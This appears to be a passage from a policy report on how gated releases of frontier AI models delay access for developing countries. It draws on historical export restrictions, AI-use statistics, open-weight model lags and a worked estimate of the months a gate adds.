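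Only 57% of the country-technology pairs in the update produced estimates that passed its tests of plausibility and precision. For 2G, only 23 of 110 did. Comin and Hobijn had similar trouble, which they attribute to noisy data, records that begin long after a technology arrived, and upheavals such as civil war or decolonisation that distort the curve. They also suspect that their average lags for poor countries are too short, because those countries often lack data on older technologies, which spread more slowly.

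### Why the averages cannot isolate deliberate denial

The estimated lag includes delays from every cause, such as high prices, a shortage of engineers, a weak electricity supply, or a foreign government's refusal to sell. A university that can't get an export licence could show the same lag as one that can't afford the machine. It is therefore impossible to say how much of the 45-year average came from deliberate restrictions.

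The choice of technologies makes denial of access even harder to detect. Comin and Mestieri, and later Fink and colleagues, picked major technologies with data from both rich and poor countries. A technology that its owners had kept from most of the world would probably not be in the sample.

These studies also treat two delays as one. In Comin and Mestieri's model, the adoption lag is both the time until a technology first arrives and the age of the best version in use. That may be reasonable for tractors, but a country can get its first AI chatbot almost immediately and still wait months for each new frontier model. According to Fink and colleagues, the US share of traffic to generative AI services fell from over 70% at launch to about 25% within a month. The adoption lag for chatbots was therefore close to zero in many countries, but we can't infer from this how long they will wait for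 a restricted model.

The intensity figures are more useful for judging what would happen if developers lifted their restrictions. The internet reached most countries in the sample within about ten years, but developing economies still use it far less. Even with earlier access to a model, countries would still have to pay for data connections and train staff, such as those in a tax office.

Better evidence on deliberate denial comes from three technologies that the US government restricted or degraded: supercomputers, satellite navigation and encryption.

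### Supercomputers for India

In the 1980s India wanted an American Cray X-MP supercomputer for weather forecasting. The United States worried that India would use it to design nuclear weapons and missiles, and offered only a smaller model. The minister K. Natwar Singh told the Rajya Sabha, India's upper house of parliament, that the United States would release the XMP-14 but not the larger XMP-24 (Rajya Sabha, *Purchase of Cray XMP-14 Super Computer from U.S.A*, 1987). He said that the two used identical processors and that the smaller one met India's needs.

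*Fray over Cray* (Martin and Raghuram, 1996) reports that the machine stayed under direct US security at the weather centre in New Delhi until 1994, and that the United States barred its use for space and nuclear research. Indian newspapers complained in 1992 that the centre had turned away engineers who wanted to use the machine for work on combat aircraft and missiles.

A second sale, of a $10 million Cray supercomputer to the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, fell through, according to a March 1993 Washington Post article reprinted in Cray History's *Delayed delivery obsoleted a Cray XMP-EA SN1205 before delivery*. Cray built the machine around 1990, but US officials argued for two years about how to prevent its misuse, and India pulled out in December 1992. By then the technology was 11 years old, and Cray couldn't find another buyer.

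India had already begun to build its own supercomputers. According to an account hosted by UNIDO, the UN's industrial development agency, the government launched a programme in 1987, mainly because of the delays in getting the weather-forecasting Cray, but also because of a firm belief that India had the scientists to do it. A new state centre, C-DAC, received about $10 million and had a working machine, the PARAM, within three years. It linked as many as 256 small computers that anyone could buy. By 1993 the latest PARAM cost about $350,000 and was 28 times as powerful as the Bangalore Cray, though far less powerful than the best Crays.

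The PARAM was a weaker substitute for a Cray than its raw power suggested. Buyers had to adapt their programs to it, and people disputed how well it ran the weather centre's forecasting code. Lokesh Bhasin, who had worked on that project for C-DAC, told Martin and Raghuram that the results were inexact and the performance unstable. C-DAC's director, V. P. Bhatkar, replied that the machine had met its targets even though the program was written for a Cray. Bhasin worked for Cray's parent company by then, so both men had a commercial interest in the dispute. Better evidence comes from India's main nuclear research centre, which had built its own parallel computers but was planning to buy a Cray for its high-speed work.

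The restriction lasted about nine years, from 1987 or slightly earlier until 1996, when Martin and Raghuram reported that the United States had relaxed its controls and that Cray was selling in India again. They do not establish why the policy changed. Bhatkar suspected that the Americans wanted to stop India's computer industry from developing. The scientist C. K. Raju feared that India would neglect its own machines if it bought Crays, and that the United States would then refuse to sell it the next generation. His fear was plausible. Down To Earth's *Giga hit or mega flop?* (1998) reports that when C-DAC unveiled the PARAM 10000, the United States had just announced further limits on exports of fast computers to countries like India.

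Americans disagreed about whether the policy had worked. Gary Milhollin, who ran a research group opposed to the spread of nuclear weapons, said that forcing India to build its own machine vindicated the policy, since a country's ability to make a weaker weapon is no reason to sell it a stronger one. Cray's Lisa Kjaer said that the government had created a competitor. They could both be right, because the policy may have slowed India's military work while losing Cray customers. It also left the United States with no say over how India used the machines it built. The weather centre's Cray came with American conditions, but India could use a PARAM in its nuclear programme or sell one to Iran.

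### Degraded satellite navigation

The US military built the Global Positioning System (GPS) and offered civilians a free signal, but for about ten years from 1990 it deliberately made that signal less accurate through a feature called Selective Availability. Civilians everywhere, including Americans, got the degraded signal, while the military had a precise one. The arrangement resembles the paired release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

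Users found a way, called differential GPS, to correct the error that the US government had added to the signal. A receiver at a known location compares its true position with the one GPS gives it and broadcasts the difference to nearby receivers. *Selective Availability*, a US government page, says that the US Coast Guard's version was accurate to between one and three metres, better than the ordinary signal even after the government stopped adding the error. But the correction depends on nearby stations, so places without them had only the less accurate signal.

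The degraded GPS signal was still good enough to become the world standard. The White House's *Improving the Civilian Global Positioning System (GPS)* (2000) reported more than four million users and an $8 billion market when the degradation ended. Another government document, *GPS SA Factsheet*, attributes the signal's adoption to the decision to give away both the signal and the receiver design specification. Users probably accepted the poor accuracy because the service was free and nothing better was widely available.

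The United States stopped degrading the GPS signal on the night of 1 May 2000. Clinton (2000) said in *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals* that civilians would be able to find their position up to ten times more accurately. He had promised in 1996 to end the degradation by 2006, partly to encourage the rest of the world to adopt GPS. By 2000, threat assessments had concluded that ending it would barely affect national security. The military had also shown that it could block GPS in a single region when necessary, so it no longer needed to degrade the signal worldwide.

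Existing receivers became more accurate immediately, without modification, but doubts about the service remained. The United States could still degrade the signal, and after the attacks of September 2001 it had to repeat that it did not intend to. In 2007 it announced that the next generation of satellites would not have this capability, because it had worried civilian users around the world. The European Union meanwhile went ahead with its own system, Galileo. Its continued wish for independence would make sense if governments care about who controls a service as well as how good it is today.

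### Export-controlled encryption

US export rules long treated encryption, which scrambles data so that outsiders can't read it, as a weapon. The Congressional Research Service's 2001 report *Encryption Export Controls* explains that officials generally allowed exports of commercial products with 40-bit keys. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 56-bit key takes about 65,000 times as long to guess as a 40-bit one. Americans could use keys of any length within the United States, so the rules created a gap between countries, although some foreign banks and subsidiaries of US companies could get stronger products.

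Foreign companies filled much of the gap. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) found 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 products from 29 countries in December 1997. At least 167 of the 805 used strong encryption. The German firm Brokat, which had barely existed four years earlier, had taken half of the European market for internet banking software. It started by offering German banks stronger encryption than they could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers.

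The survey doesn't prove that export controls caused this growth. Americans for Computer Privacy, which campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the survey. The internet was also growing fast, and Hoffman and colleagues suggested further research to separate its effect from that of regulation. They also describe a 1996 US government study, which found that American software still dominated world markets. It also found that buyers couldn't check how strong a product really was, so some chose foreign products that were weaker than their labels claimed.

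Developing countries produced few of these substitutes for American encryption products. Britain, Germany, Canada, Australia, Switzerland, Sweden, the Netherlands and Israel made almost three quarters of the foreign products. India, South Africa and Argentina each had at least one, and Mexico's total rose from one to six in less than two years. A bank in a country that made none could still buy from Germany. Good encryption methods were public and software was cheap to copy, so replacing the American products was much easier than replacing a Cray supercomputer. *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016) later described products for sale or free download all over the world.

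In all three cases, users worked around the restriction with something the US government had left available. India could buy ordinary computers and link them, ships could correct the degraded signal, and programmers could read published mathematics. A country that wants to replace a frontier AI model needs a comparable open-weight model or enough chips to train its own, and may be unable to get either.

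The United States loosened its encryption controls in stages. In 1996 companies could export 56-bit products if they promised to develop, within two years, a way for the authorities to recover the keys. In 1998 the government dropped that condition. From January 2000 companies could export products with keys of any length to most private users after a technical review, except in seven countries that the United States accused of supporting terrorism. The restriction therefore affected ordinary foreign buyers for most of the 1990s, although the rules behind it dated from the Cold War.

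The US government faced pressure to relax its export controls on encryption. American companies complained that they were losing sales, members of Congress introduced bills to loosen the controls, and in May 1999 a federal appeals court ruled against part of them on free-speech grounds. Other courts had upheld the controls, so the legal threat was uncertain. Foreign competition strengthened the companies' argument, because the controls were doing less and less to keep strong encryption out of foreign hands.

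Foreign governments were the last to benefit. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) says that the United States kept the power to review sales of strong encryption to foreign governments and military organisations. In October 2000 the United States removed the distinction between government and private buyers for 23 countries, including the members of the European Union. In most developing countries, a ministry could therefore still face a licensing process that private buyers did not.

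The policy also damaged trust in American products. According to a US advisory committee that Hoffman and colleagues cite, foreign governments and security companies often told customers that all American encryption had a back door for the US government. The committee called this a misreading, perhaps deliberate, of the key-recovery policy. Foreign companies had a commercial motive to spread the claim, but the American demand for recoverable keys made it easy to believe.

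Even so, governments whose citizens had faced the American limits agreed to controls of their own. In December 1998 the 33 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls on arms and on technology with military uses, agreed to review exports of mass-market encryption with keys longer than 64 bits. Britain and Germany were members, although their companies were gaining from the American restrictions. These governments cooperated despite having been denied the technology, but they also made encryption themselves and had their own security reasons to limit its spread. Most developing countries had neither of these reasons to cooperate.

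## How AI use and model availability differ between countries now

AI chatbots reached most countries almost at once, unlike the supercomputers that India wanted in the 1980s. People in rich countries still use chatbots much more, mostly for reasons other than restricted releases.

### How many people use AI

The broadest estimates come from Microsoft, which measures the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in a given period. Its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) covers 147 economies and estimates that share for the first quarter at 17.8% worldwide, 27.5% in the Global North and 15.4% in the Global South. For the second quarter, the figures were 18.8%, 28.8% and 16.2%, according to *微软报告* (2026) from the Chinese news site IT之家. The table shows some country estimates.

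| Country | First half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 59.4% | 70.1% | 18% |
| Singapore | 58.6% | 63.4% | 8% |
| France | 40.9% | 47.8% | 17% |
| United States | 26.3% | 31.3% | 19% |
| Vietnam | 21.2% | 26.5% | 25% |
| South Africa | 19.3% | 23.1% | 20% |
| Brazil | 15.6% | 19.1% | 22% |
| India | 14.2% | 17.6% | 24% |
| Indonesia | 11.7% | 14.1% | 21% |
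| Kenya | 7.8% | 8.7% | 12% |
| Bangladesh | 6.5% | 7.8% | 20% |
| Rwanda | 6.0% | 7.2% | 20% |

Microsoft reports a widening gap in AI use between the Global North and the Global South, from 9.8 percentage points in the first half of 2025 to 12.6 in the second quarter of 2026. But AI use grew at nearly the same rate in both groups, by about 26% in the North and 24% in the South, so the share of people using AI in the North has stayed at just under 1.8 times the share in the South.

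The second quarter of 2026 included the launch of Mythos Preview and the first weeks of the June shutdown, but neither visibly changed these figures. This is unsurprising because few people anywhere used Mythos, and most people use chatbots that anyone can use.

Early access to the best models clearly does not determine how many people in a country use AI. The United States develops many of the leading models and usually gets them first, but it ranks only 21st in the share of people who use AI, behind Spain and Qatar. Jordan, at 29.7%, is close behind the United States. India and Bangladesh have similar incomes per person, but the share of people who use AI is more than twice as high in India.

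### What the figures leave out

Microsoft infers most of the AI use it reports from the devices it can observe. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) explains that these are mainly Windows desktops and tablets, where the company records visits to 19 AI tools. Microsoft then scales the numbers up to allow for phones and other devices. Anyone who makes one visit in the period counts as a user. The method is probably least reliable where most people go online by phone, because the estimate then depends on a few computer owners, who are likely to be richer than their neighbours. It may also miss people who use a chatbot built into a messaging app, or a local service that runs on a downloaded model.

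When Microsoft has too little data on a country, it uses a regional average. This seems to be common in Africa. Ghana, Nigeria, Niger and nine other West African countries all have exactly 10.1% in the first quarter of 2026, and Ethiopia, Uganda and six others in or near East Africa all have 7.6%. These figures therefore don't show whether AI use is higher in Ghana than in Niger.

The World Bank's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* uses web traffic instead, and reports that in May 2025 an average internet user in a high-income country visited ChatGPT nearly 50 times as often as one in a low-income country. The ratio was 8 for lower-middle-income countries and 3 for upper-middle-income ones. These gaps are larger than Microsoft's partly because they count visits, so someone who uses ChatGPT every day adds far more than someone who tried it once. Misra, Wang and colleagues at Microsoft object in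 *Measuring AI Diffusion* (2025) that such figures overlook the third of the world's population without reliable internet access. This omission is a serious flaw in a measure of total use, but it makes the figures better for studying what limits use among people who are already online.

The World Bank's *Strengthening AI Foundations* (2025) found that middle-income countries, led by Brazil, India, Indonesia and Vietnam, produced more than 40% of ChatGPT's traffic in mid-2025. But these countries have about three quarters of the world's people, so their use per person was still well below average.

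Anthropic's Economic Index divides each country's share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population, so a score of 1 means that the two shares are equal. In September 2025 Singapore scored 4.6 and Canada 2.9, while Indonesia scored 0.36, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. The average working-age Singaporean used Claude about 17 times as much as the average working-age Indian. In Microsoft's data, the share of people who use AI is less than four times as high in Singapore as in India. The gap is larger in Anthropic's data partly because the index measures how much people use Claude, not how many people use AI, and partly because Claude is a single product popular with programmers, who are more common in rich countries.

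All three sources measure use, which is only loosely related to the access gap. A student who asks a free chatbot one question and an engineer who runs the newest model all day can both count as one user in Microsoft's figures. None of these statistics records which model people used. They also cover individuals, so they are weak evidence of whether a ministry or a central bank can use AI in its own work.

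In July 2026 a panel of 40 scientists appointed to advise the UN reviewed the evidence. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) estimates that over a billion people use conversational AI each week and finds that adoption in the Global South is far behind the North. It also warns that most research on AI's effects comes from high-income, English-speaking places, and that economic studies favour large firms and formal jobs. This means there is the least evidence about the countries with the fewest users.

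### Barriers that exist without a gate

People without electricity or an internet connection cannot use any model, gated or not. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* estimates that nearly four billion people lack the basics needed to use AI. In the company's 2026 figures, 98.1% of people in the Global North have electricity, compared with 88.9% in the Global South, and 90.1% use the internet, compared with 65.7%. The electricity figures probably understate the problem, because people connected to the grid may not have reliable power.

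By a rough calculation, raising internet access in the South to northern levels would close almost half of the gap in AI use. There are about 31 AI users for every 100 internet users in the North and 23 in the South. If new internet users in the South took up AI at the same rate as existing ones, AI use there would rise from 15.4% to about 21%. This is probably an overestimate, because people who are still offline tend to be poorer and less educated than those who are online.

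Internet access explains less of the gap in AI use in the poorest countries. The World Bank's fifty-fold difference is between people who are already online, so most of it must have other causes.

Price is one possible reason for these differences. The main chatbots have free versions, so price matters less for occasional questions than for heavy use. A $20 monthly subscription comes to $240 a year, which is a minor expense for an American firm but more than most households in Malawi could afford. Software companies that build services on a model pay for every answer, and their customers may be too poor to cover the cost.

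Language is another factor. People speak more than 7,000 languages. The UN panel reports that over 1,000 now have the social, digital and data foundations for inclusion in AI systems, but that developers build and test models for only a small fraction. Microsoft says AI use is low in countries such as Malawi and Laos, even after adjusting for income and internet access, because their main languages have little digital text to train models on. Malawi is a poor example because its published figure is identical to those of Angola, Madagascar and Mozambique, and is probably a regional average. Laos is better evidence because it has its own figure.

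AI use rose in South Korea and Japan as models improved in each country's language. In Japan, it rose from 16.7% to 22.5% in less than a year. On one widely used test of general knowledge, accuracy in Japanese went from about 50% with GPT-3.5 Turbo to 80% with GPT-4o, and the gap with English shrank from 20 percentage points to 9. On a harder test, GPT-5 scored slightly higher in Japanese than in English. Microsoft also links a jump in South Korean use to the release of GPT-5, which was much better in Korean than earlier models. But The Decoder, a technology news site, lists a new national AI law and a craze for AI-generated cartoon images among the causes, so language improvements don't explain the whole increase. If new models do bring the largest gains in languages other than English, restricting access to a general-purpose model for a long time would hurt a Swahili speaker more than an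 English speaker.

AI use also depends on skills. About 70% of people in the North have basic digital skills, compared with 48% in the South, according to Microsoft. The UN panel reports that about a third of teachers used AI in 2024, and that the most common reason others gave for not using it was a lack of knowledge and skills. Organisations also need staff who can act on a model's results. In India, AI has helped to screen over 600,000 people for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. This saved the sight of thousands of patients because a network of clinics already existed to treat them.

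The kind of work people do also affects how useful a chatbot is. Premier Media's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) reprints a World Bank announcement that the share of jobs generative AI might automate is more than three times as large in rich countries as elsewhere. Farmers and market traders draft fewer documents than office workers, so they would probably use today's chatbots less even if the chatbots were free and fluent in every language.

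Finally, developers keep lists of the countries they serve. These lists are older than the gates of 2026 and apply to ordinary products as well as the most dangerous ones. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, have long excluded China, Russia and Iran. The lists affect relatively few developing countries, and Anthropic's index covers more than 150 countries. Some people in excluded countries also seem to get around the lists. By Microsoft's estimates, Iran and Russia were among the fifteen economies where AI use grew fastest between early 2025 and early 2026, although its coverage of both is poor and Russians have chatbots of their own.

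Lifting every restriction on frontier models would remove only the last of these barriers. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* recommends that developing countries adapt cheap, task-specific "small AI" to local needs instead of building frontier models. This is reasonable advice for a health or farming ministry, but it doesn't help a central bank find out whether hackers can get into its payment system.

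### How far open-weight models lag behind

A country outside a gate can turn to open-weight models, so how much it loses depends on how far behind they are. The usual way to measure the lag is to take the date an open model came out and subtract the date when a closed model first scored at least as well on the same test:

lag = release date of the open model − first date a closed model reached that score

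*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index of difficult tests in June 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier, so GLM-5.2's lag was 3.4 months. This figure can't be used to predict how long an open model will take to match Fable 5, which was released in June 2026 and scored 60.

*How far behind are open models?* comes closer to measuring what an excluded country cares about, which is how long it has to wait for a given level of performance. It sets a series of thresholds on 17 tests and records the time between the first closed model and the first open model to cross each one. Suppose closed models score 70 in January and 80 in June, and no open model reaches 70 until one scores 80 in November. The simple formula gives a lag of five months, but the threshold method also counts the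 ten months that a hospital needing a score of 70 would have waited for an open model. This is why the paper includes a gap of about ten months for Kimi K2.5, another Chinese model, even though it was less than ten months behind the frontier when it came out.

The estimated lag depends at least as much on the choice of test as on the method. The same analysis found that open models lagged by 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so a model may do better on them than on unfamiliar work. Only eight of the tests were private, but the difference is large enough to suggest the shorter estimates are too favourable to open models.

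Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects the research group's estimates, which use an index that combines many tests into one scale. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a separate estimate by Britain's AI Security Institute for hacking ability.

| Source | Date | Ability tested | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
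| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| Semafor, on the British institute | August 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Judging furniture assembly from photos | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Open models seem to lag the frontier by about four months in general ability and six or seven in hacking, though the true figures may be a few months longer. Ee and Kraprayoon's estimate of eight months, based on past trends, is within this range. The increase in the average lag from three months to four is too small to show that open models are falling further behind, especially since the two averages cover different models.

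Open-weight models may lag furthest behind the closed models with the most restricted access. In October, Epoch AI ranked GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model for hacking. People were already using GLM-5.3 in August, so if the lag of six to seven months is measured from its release, the model matches closed models from around the start of 2026, before Mythos Preview. Defenders without access to Mythos would then still have had no downloadable equivalent six months after it came out.

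### Which open models people use, and on what hardware

There is little evidence on the use of open-weight models in developing countries, and the best of it is about DeepSeek. According to Microsoft data reported by The Decoder, this Chinese company has 89% of the market in China, and its use in Africa is two to four times higher than elsewhere. DeepSeek is free and publishes its models' weights, both of which could make it attractive where people have little money.

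However, Microsoft counts visits to DeepSeek's own service, and an African student who uses that service depends on DeepSeek as much as a ChatGPT user depends on OpenAI. Running the model on a local machine avoids this dependence and, as the UN panel points out, can keep sensitive data in the country, but Microsoft's figures do not show how many people do this.

American and European developers also publish weights. The American company Thinking Machines released Inkling in July 2026 under a licence that lets anyone use and modify it, and the French company Mistral has published open-weight models for years. Comparable figures for how much people in developing countries use these models are hard to find. The DeepSeek data show that a Chinese chatbot is popular in Africa, but not that governments there have replaced American models with Chinese ones.

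The best open models need a lot of hardware. Tunguz (2026), an investor, lists the Chinese model Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion parameters and Inkling at 975 billion. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, Kimi K3 takes up 1.4 terabytes of memory. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, has 80 gigabytes, so holding the model would take at least 18 of them, and serving many users at once would take more. Inkling, compressed the same way, would need at least seven. Each chip costs tens of thousands of dollars, and 18 of them can draw over 12 kilowatts, not counting cooling. A bank or a national cyber agency could afford this hardware, but a district hospital could not.

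People with less money can run a smaller model. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a graphics card sold for video games matched the frontier within a year. A university department could then work offline with roughly the ability that the best models had a year earlier. That lag is much longer than four months, so estimates based on the largest open models understate it for anyone who has to use their own modest computer.

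The alternative is to rent a large open model over the internet, which is not always cheap. Tunguz calculates that in July 2026 the typical leading open-weight model cost only about 15% less than GPT-5.2, though the cheapest, DeepSeek V4 Flash, cost about 90% less. ORF Middle East says Chinese models cost a fraction of the price of American ones, but this is true of only some of them. Renting also makes users dependent on a foreign supplier again, although several companies can host the same open model, so a user can switch if one withdraws.

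### When an older model is good enough

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and other multi-step tasks that made Anthropic's models a commercial success. By contrast, they say, nobody used DeepSeek's R1 of January 2025 for valuable work, despite the enormous attention it attracted. If they are right, open models became a serious substitute only in the summer of 2026, a few months after strict gating began.

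For a lot of work, a delay of a few months does little harm, because a model that could summarise medical records or answer farmers' questions in June can still do so in December. The UN panel found the clearest productivity gains in well-defined tasks, such as writing and coding, which an open model can often handle. The case that open models suffice is weaker for smaller languages, because the panel reports that models give unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data. It also reports that safeguards designed elsewhere may miss local dangers, such as a scam that uses East African mobile money. A government can adapt an open model to deal with these problems if it has the engineers.

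Security is different because a defender's tool has to keep up with the attackers' tools. Suppose a revenue authority checks its tax software with GLM-5.3 and fixes every flaw the model finds. The authority is then fairly well protected against criminals who use the same model, but much less so against a foreign intelligence service with a better one. A flaw that only a frontier model can find stays unfixed until the authority gets access to such a model or a better open model is released, and attackers can use a new open model the same day.

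Open models also make slow security updates more dangerous. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported an experiment with Firefox, whose developers publish the code for a security fix before the finished update reaches users. Researchers gave these fixes to GLM-5.3, an open model, which turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser for about $1,000 each. The attacks required only one click from the victim. Attackers could do this without approval to use a restricted model, and the people most at risk are those who install updates late. For a country with few security staff, faster updates might therefore prevent more attacks than access to Mythos would.

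## How much delay a gated release adds

Open-weight models limit the delay a gated release can cause, because a country without the closed model can eventually use an equally good open one. The calculation below estimates how many months of delay the gate adds before then. It is this report's own illustration, and some of its inputs are assumptions.

### The calculation

An institution outside a gate can reach a given level of AI ability in two ways. It can wait until the gate lifts and then put the closed model to use, or wait until an open-weight model catches up and put that to use instead. Its delay is the smaller of the two sums:

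delay = min(gate length + closed set-up time, open-weight lag + open set-up time)

Set-up time runs from the day an institution can get a model to the day its staff use it in their work. During that time, the institution has to pay for the model or for computers to run it, connect it to existing systems and train people. The delay that the gate adds is the institution's delay with the gate minus the delay it would have had without one.

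Suppose a firm needs six months to set up either kind of model, and open models catch up after five months. With no gate, the firm is using the closed model after six months. With a six-month gate, the closed model would take 12 months and the open one 11, so the firm chooses the open one and the gate has added five months. A ten-year gate would also add five months, because the firm wouldn't wait for it to lift. The most that any gate can add is therefore:

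maximum added delay = open-weight lag + open set-up time − closed set-up time

If this comes out negative, the institution would have chosen the open model anyway, and the gate adds nothing.

### Three users

This section uses three examples: a well-equipped bank or cyber-response team in a middle-income country, an average firm in the same country, and a ministry in a country with poor internet connections. Their set-up times are assumptions, and the open-weight lags are rough estimates from recent releases.

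The bank wants to find flaws in its own software. Mantell and Stewart report in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that in October the best open-weight model for hacking, GLM-5.3, scored 160 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, while Mythos Preview, released in April, scored 165. The lag of six to seven months in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* is the time since closed models were only as good as GLM-5.3. The wait for an open model as good as Mythos Preview must be longer, since none had appeared after six months. Eight months is a reasonable guess, and it matches Ee and Kraprayoon's estimate from past trends.

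The firm wants help with ordinary office work and coding, where open models catch up sooner. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models on an index of general ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model whose weights were released on 4 November, scored higher than every closed model released before Fable 5.1. Those models include Fable 5, which had come out 148 days earlier, so an open model took at most about five months to overtake it.

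The ministry's internet connection is unreliable, so it has to run its open model on its own modest computers. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that models small enough for such computers take up to a year to match the frontier. The ministry would need two years to get a reliable connection and use a closed model, but only 15 months to set up a small open one.

The table shows the effect of a six-month gate on each user. All figures are in months.

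| User | Closed set-up time | Open-weight lag | Open set-up time | Delay without a gate | Delay with a six-month gate | Added by the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank or cyber team | 1 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 6 |
| Average firm | 6 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 11 | 5 |
| Ministry | 24 | 12 | 15 | 24 | 27 | 3 |

Six months is slightly longer than ENISA's 22-week wait for a Mythos model, so the bank's result is close to what happened in 2026. The other two rows are more hypothetical, because gates on general-purpose models have been much shorter. Google DeepMind gave Gemini 4 Argon to partners on 30 September and to the public on 13 October, according to Mantell and Stewart. That gate lasted 13 days, as did the one on GPT-5.6. A two-week gate delays all three users by two weeks, since none of them would switch to an open model for so short a wait.

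### From months to capability

A delay of six months matters more when models are improving quickly. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, tracks their progress with a measure called the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that it would complete half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. A delay then reduces the time horizon of the best model an institution can use by this factor:

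factor = 2^(delay in months ÷ 3.6)

A second measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI uses to estimate the general open-weight lag. According to Epoch AI, the best models have gained about 14 points a year on the index since September 2024.

| Added delay | Reduction in time horizon | Points on the Epoch index |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 1.1 times | 0.5 |
| Three months | 1.8 times | 3.5 |
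| Six months | 3.2 times | 7 |
| Twelve months | 10 times | 14 |

The best public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours. A bank six months behind would be using models with a horizon of about eight and a half hours, and one a year behind would be using models with a horizon of under three hours.

OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex six months after GPT-5, and it scored six points higher on the index. GPT-5.5 Pro came out a year after o3 and scored 15 points higher. A two-week delay amounts to about half a point, which is too small to detect with the index because the 90% confidence interval for Fable 5 runs from about 159 to 166. The index can't be used to confirm that a year's delay makes models ten times worse, because its points have no natural zero and nobody can say how many of them amount to "twice as good".

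The doubling time seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. With that margin, a six-month delay reduces the time horizon by a factor of between 2.9 and 3.6. The horizons are much less certain and could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the figure of 27 hours is less reliable than the ratios in the table.

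Equal ratios between time horizons don't always represent equal progress, however. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This is because tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Outside that range, the relationship between task length and difficulty is close to regular, so the problem matters less for today's long horizons.

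A bigger problem is that METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. The conversion therefore fits the cyber-response team best and the ministry worst. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, points out that models manage much shorter tasks in real work. At 80% reliability, horizons extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant ratio would not affect the table, but Naam also finds that between June and October, OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolated one. If real-work horizons take twice as long to double, a six-month delay reduces them by a factor of 1.8 instead of 3.2.

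The index may also overstate progress in ordinary office work. Before models that reason step by step appeared, it rose by only 6 points a year. Epoch AI found that the acceleration since then is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers. For a firm that mainly uses AI to write letters, six months of progress may be closer to three points than seven.

Progress could also speed up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises a METR finding that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't check this well, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.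 The 3.6-month doubling time probably includes some of this acceleration already. If the pace doubled again, a six-month delay would create as large a gap as a year's delay does now, a factor of ten.

### Longer gates and a change of supplier

The next table shows how many months each scenario adds to the delay. "US open models only" assumes that Chinese developers stop publishing weights, which adds three months to each open-weight lag. According to Raschka, on 3 December the best open model overall, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the frontier, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

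| Scenario | Bank or cyber team | Average firm | Ministry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month gate | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Twelve-month gate | 9 | 5 | 3 |
| Permanent gate | 9 | 5 | 3 |
| Twelve-month gate, US open models only | 12 | 8 | 6 |
| Twelve-month gate, no new open models | 12 | 12 | 12 |

The firm's delay stops growing when the gate reaches five months, and the bank's when it reaches nine. After that, a longer gate mainly changes who supplies the model. Today the new supplier would probably be Chinese, because the best open models are. Under a year-long gate, a firm that refused to use Chinese models would be delayed eight months instead of five, and many firms might not accept the extra three months to avoid them. When the gate lifted, the American developer would have to persuade a firm that had adopted an open model to spend another six months setting up a replacement for a model that already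 worked.

A gated release also stops giving defenders a head start once open models catch up, but foreign banks still cannot use the original model while access remains restricted.

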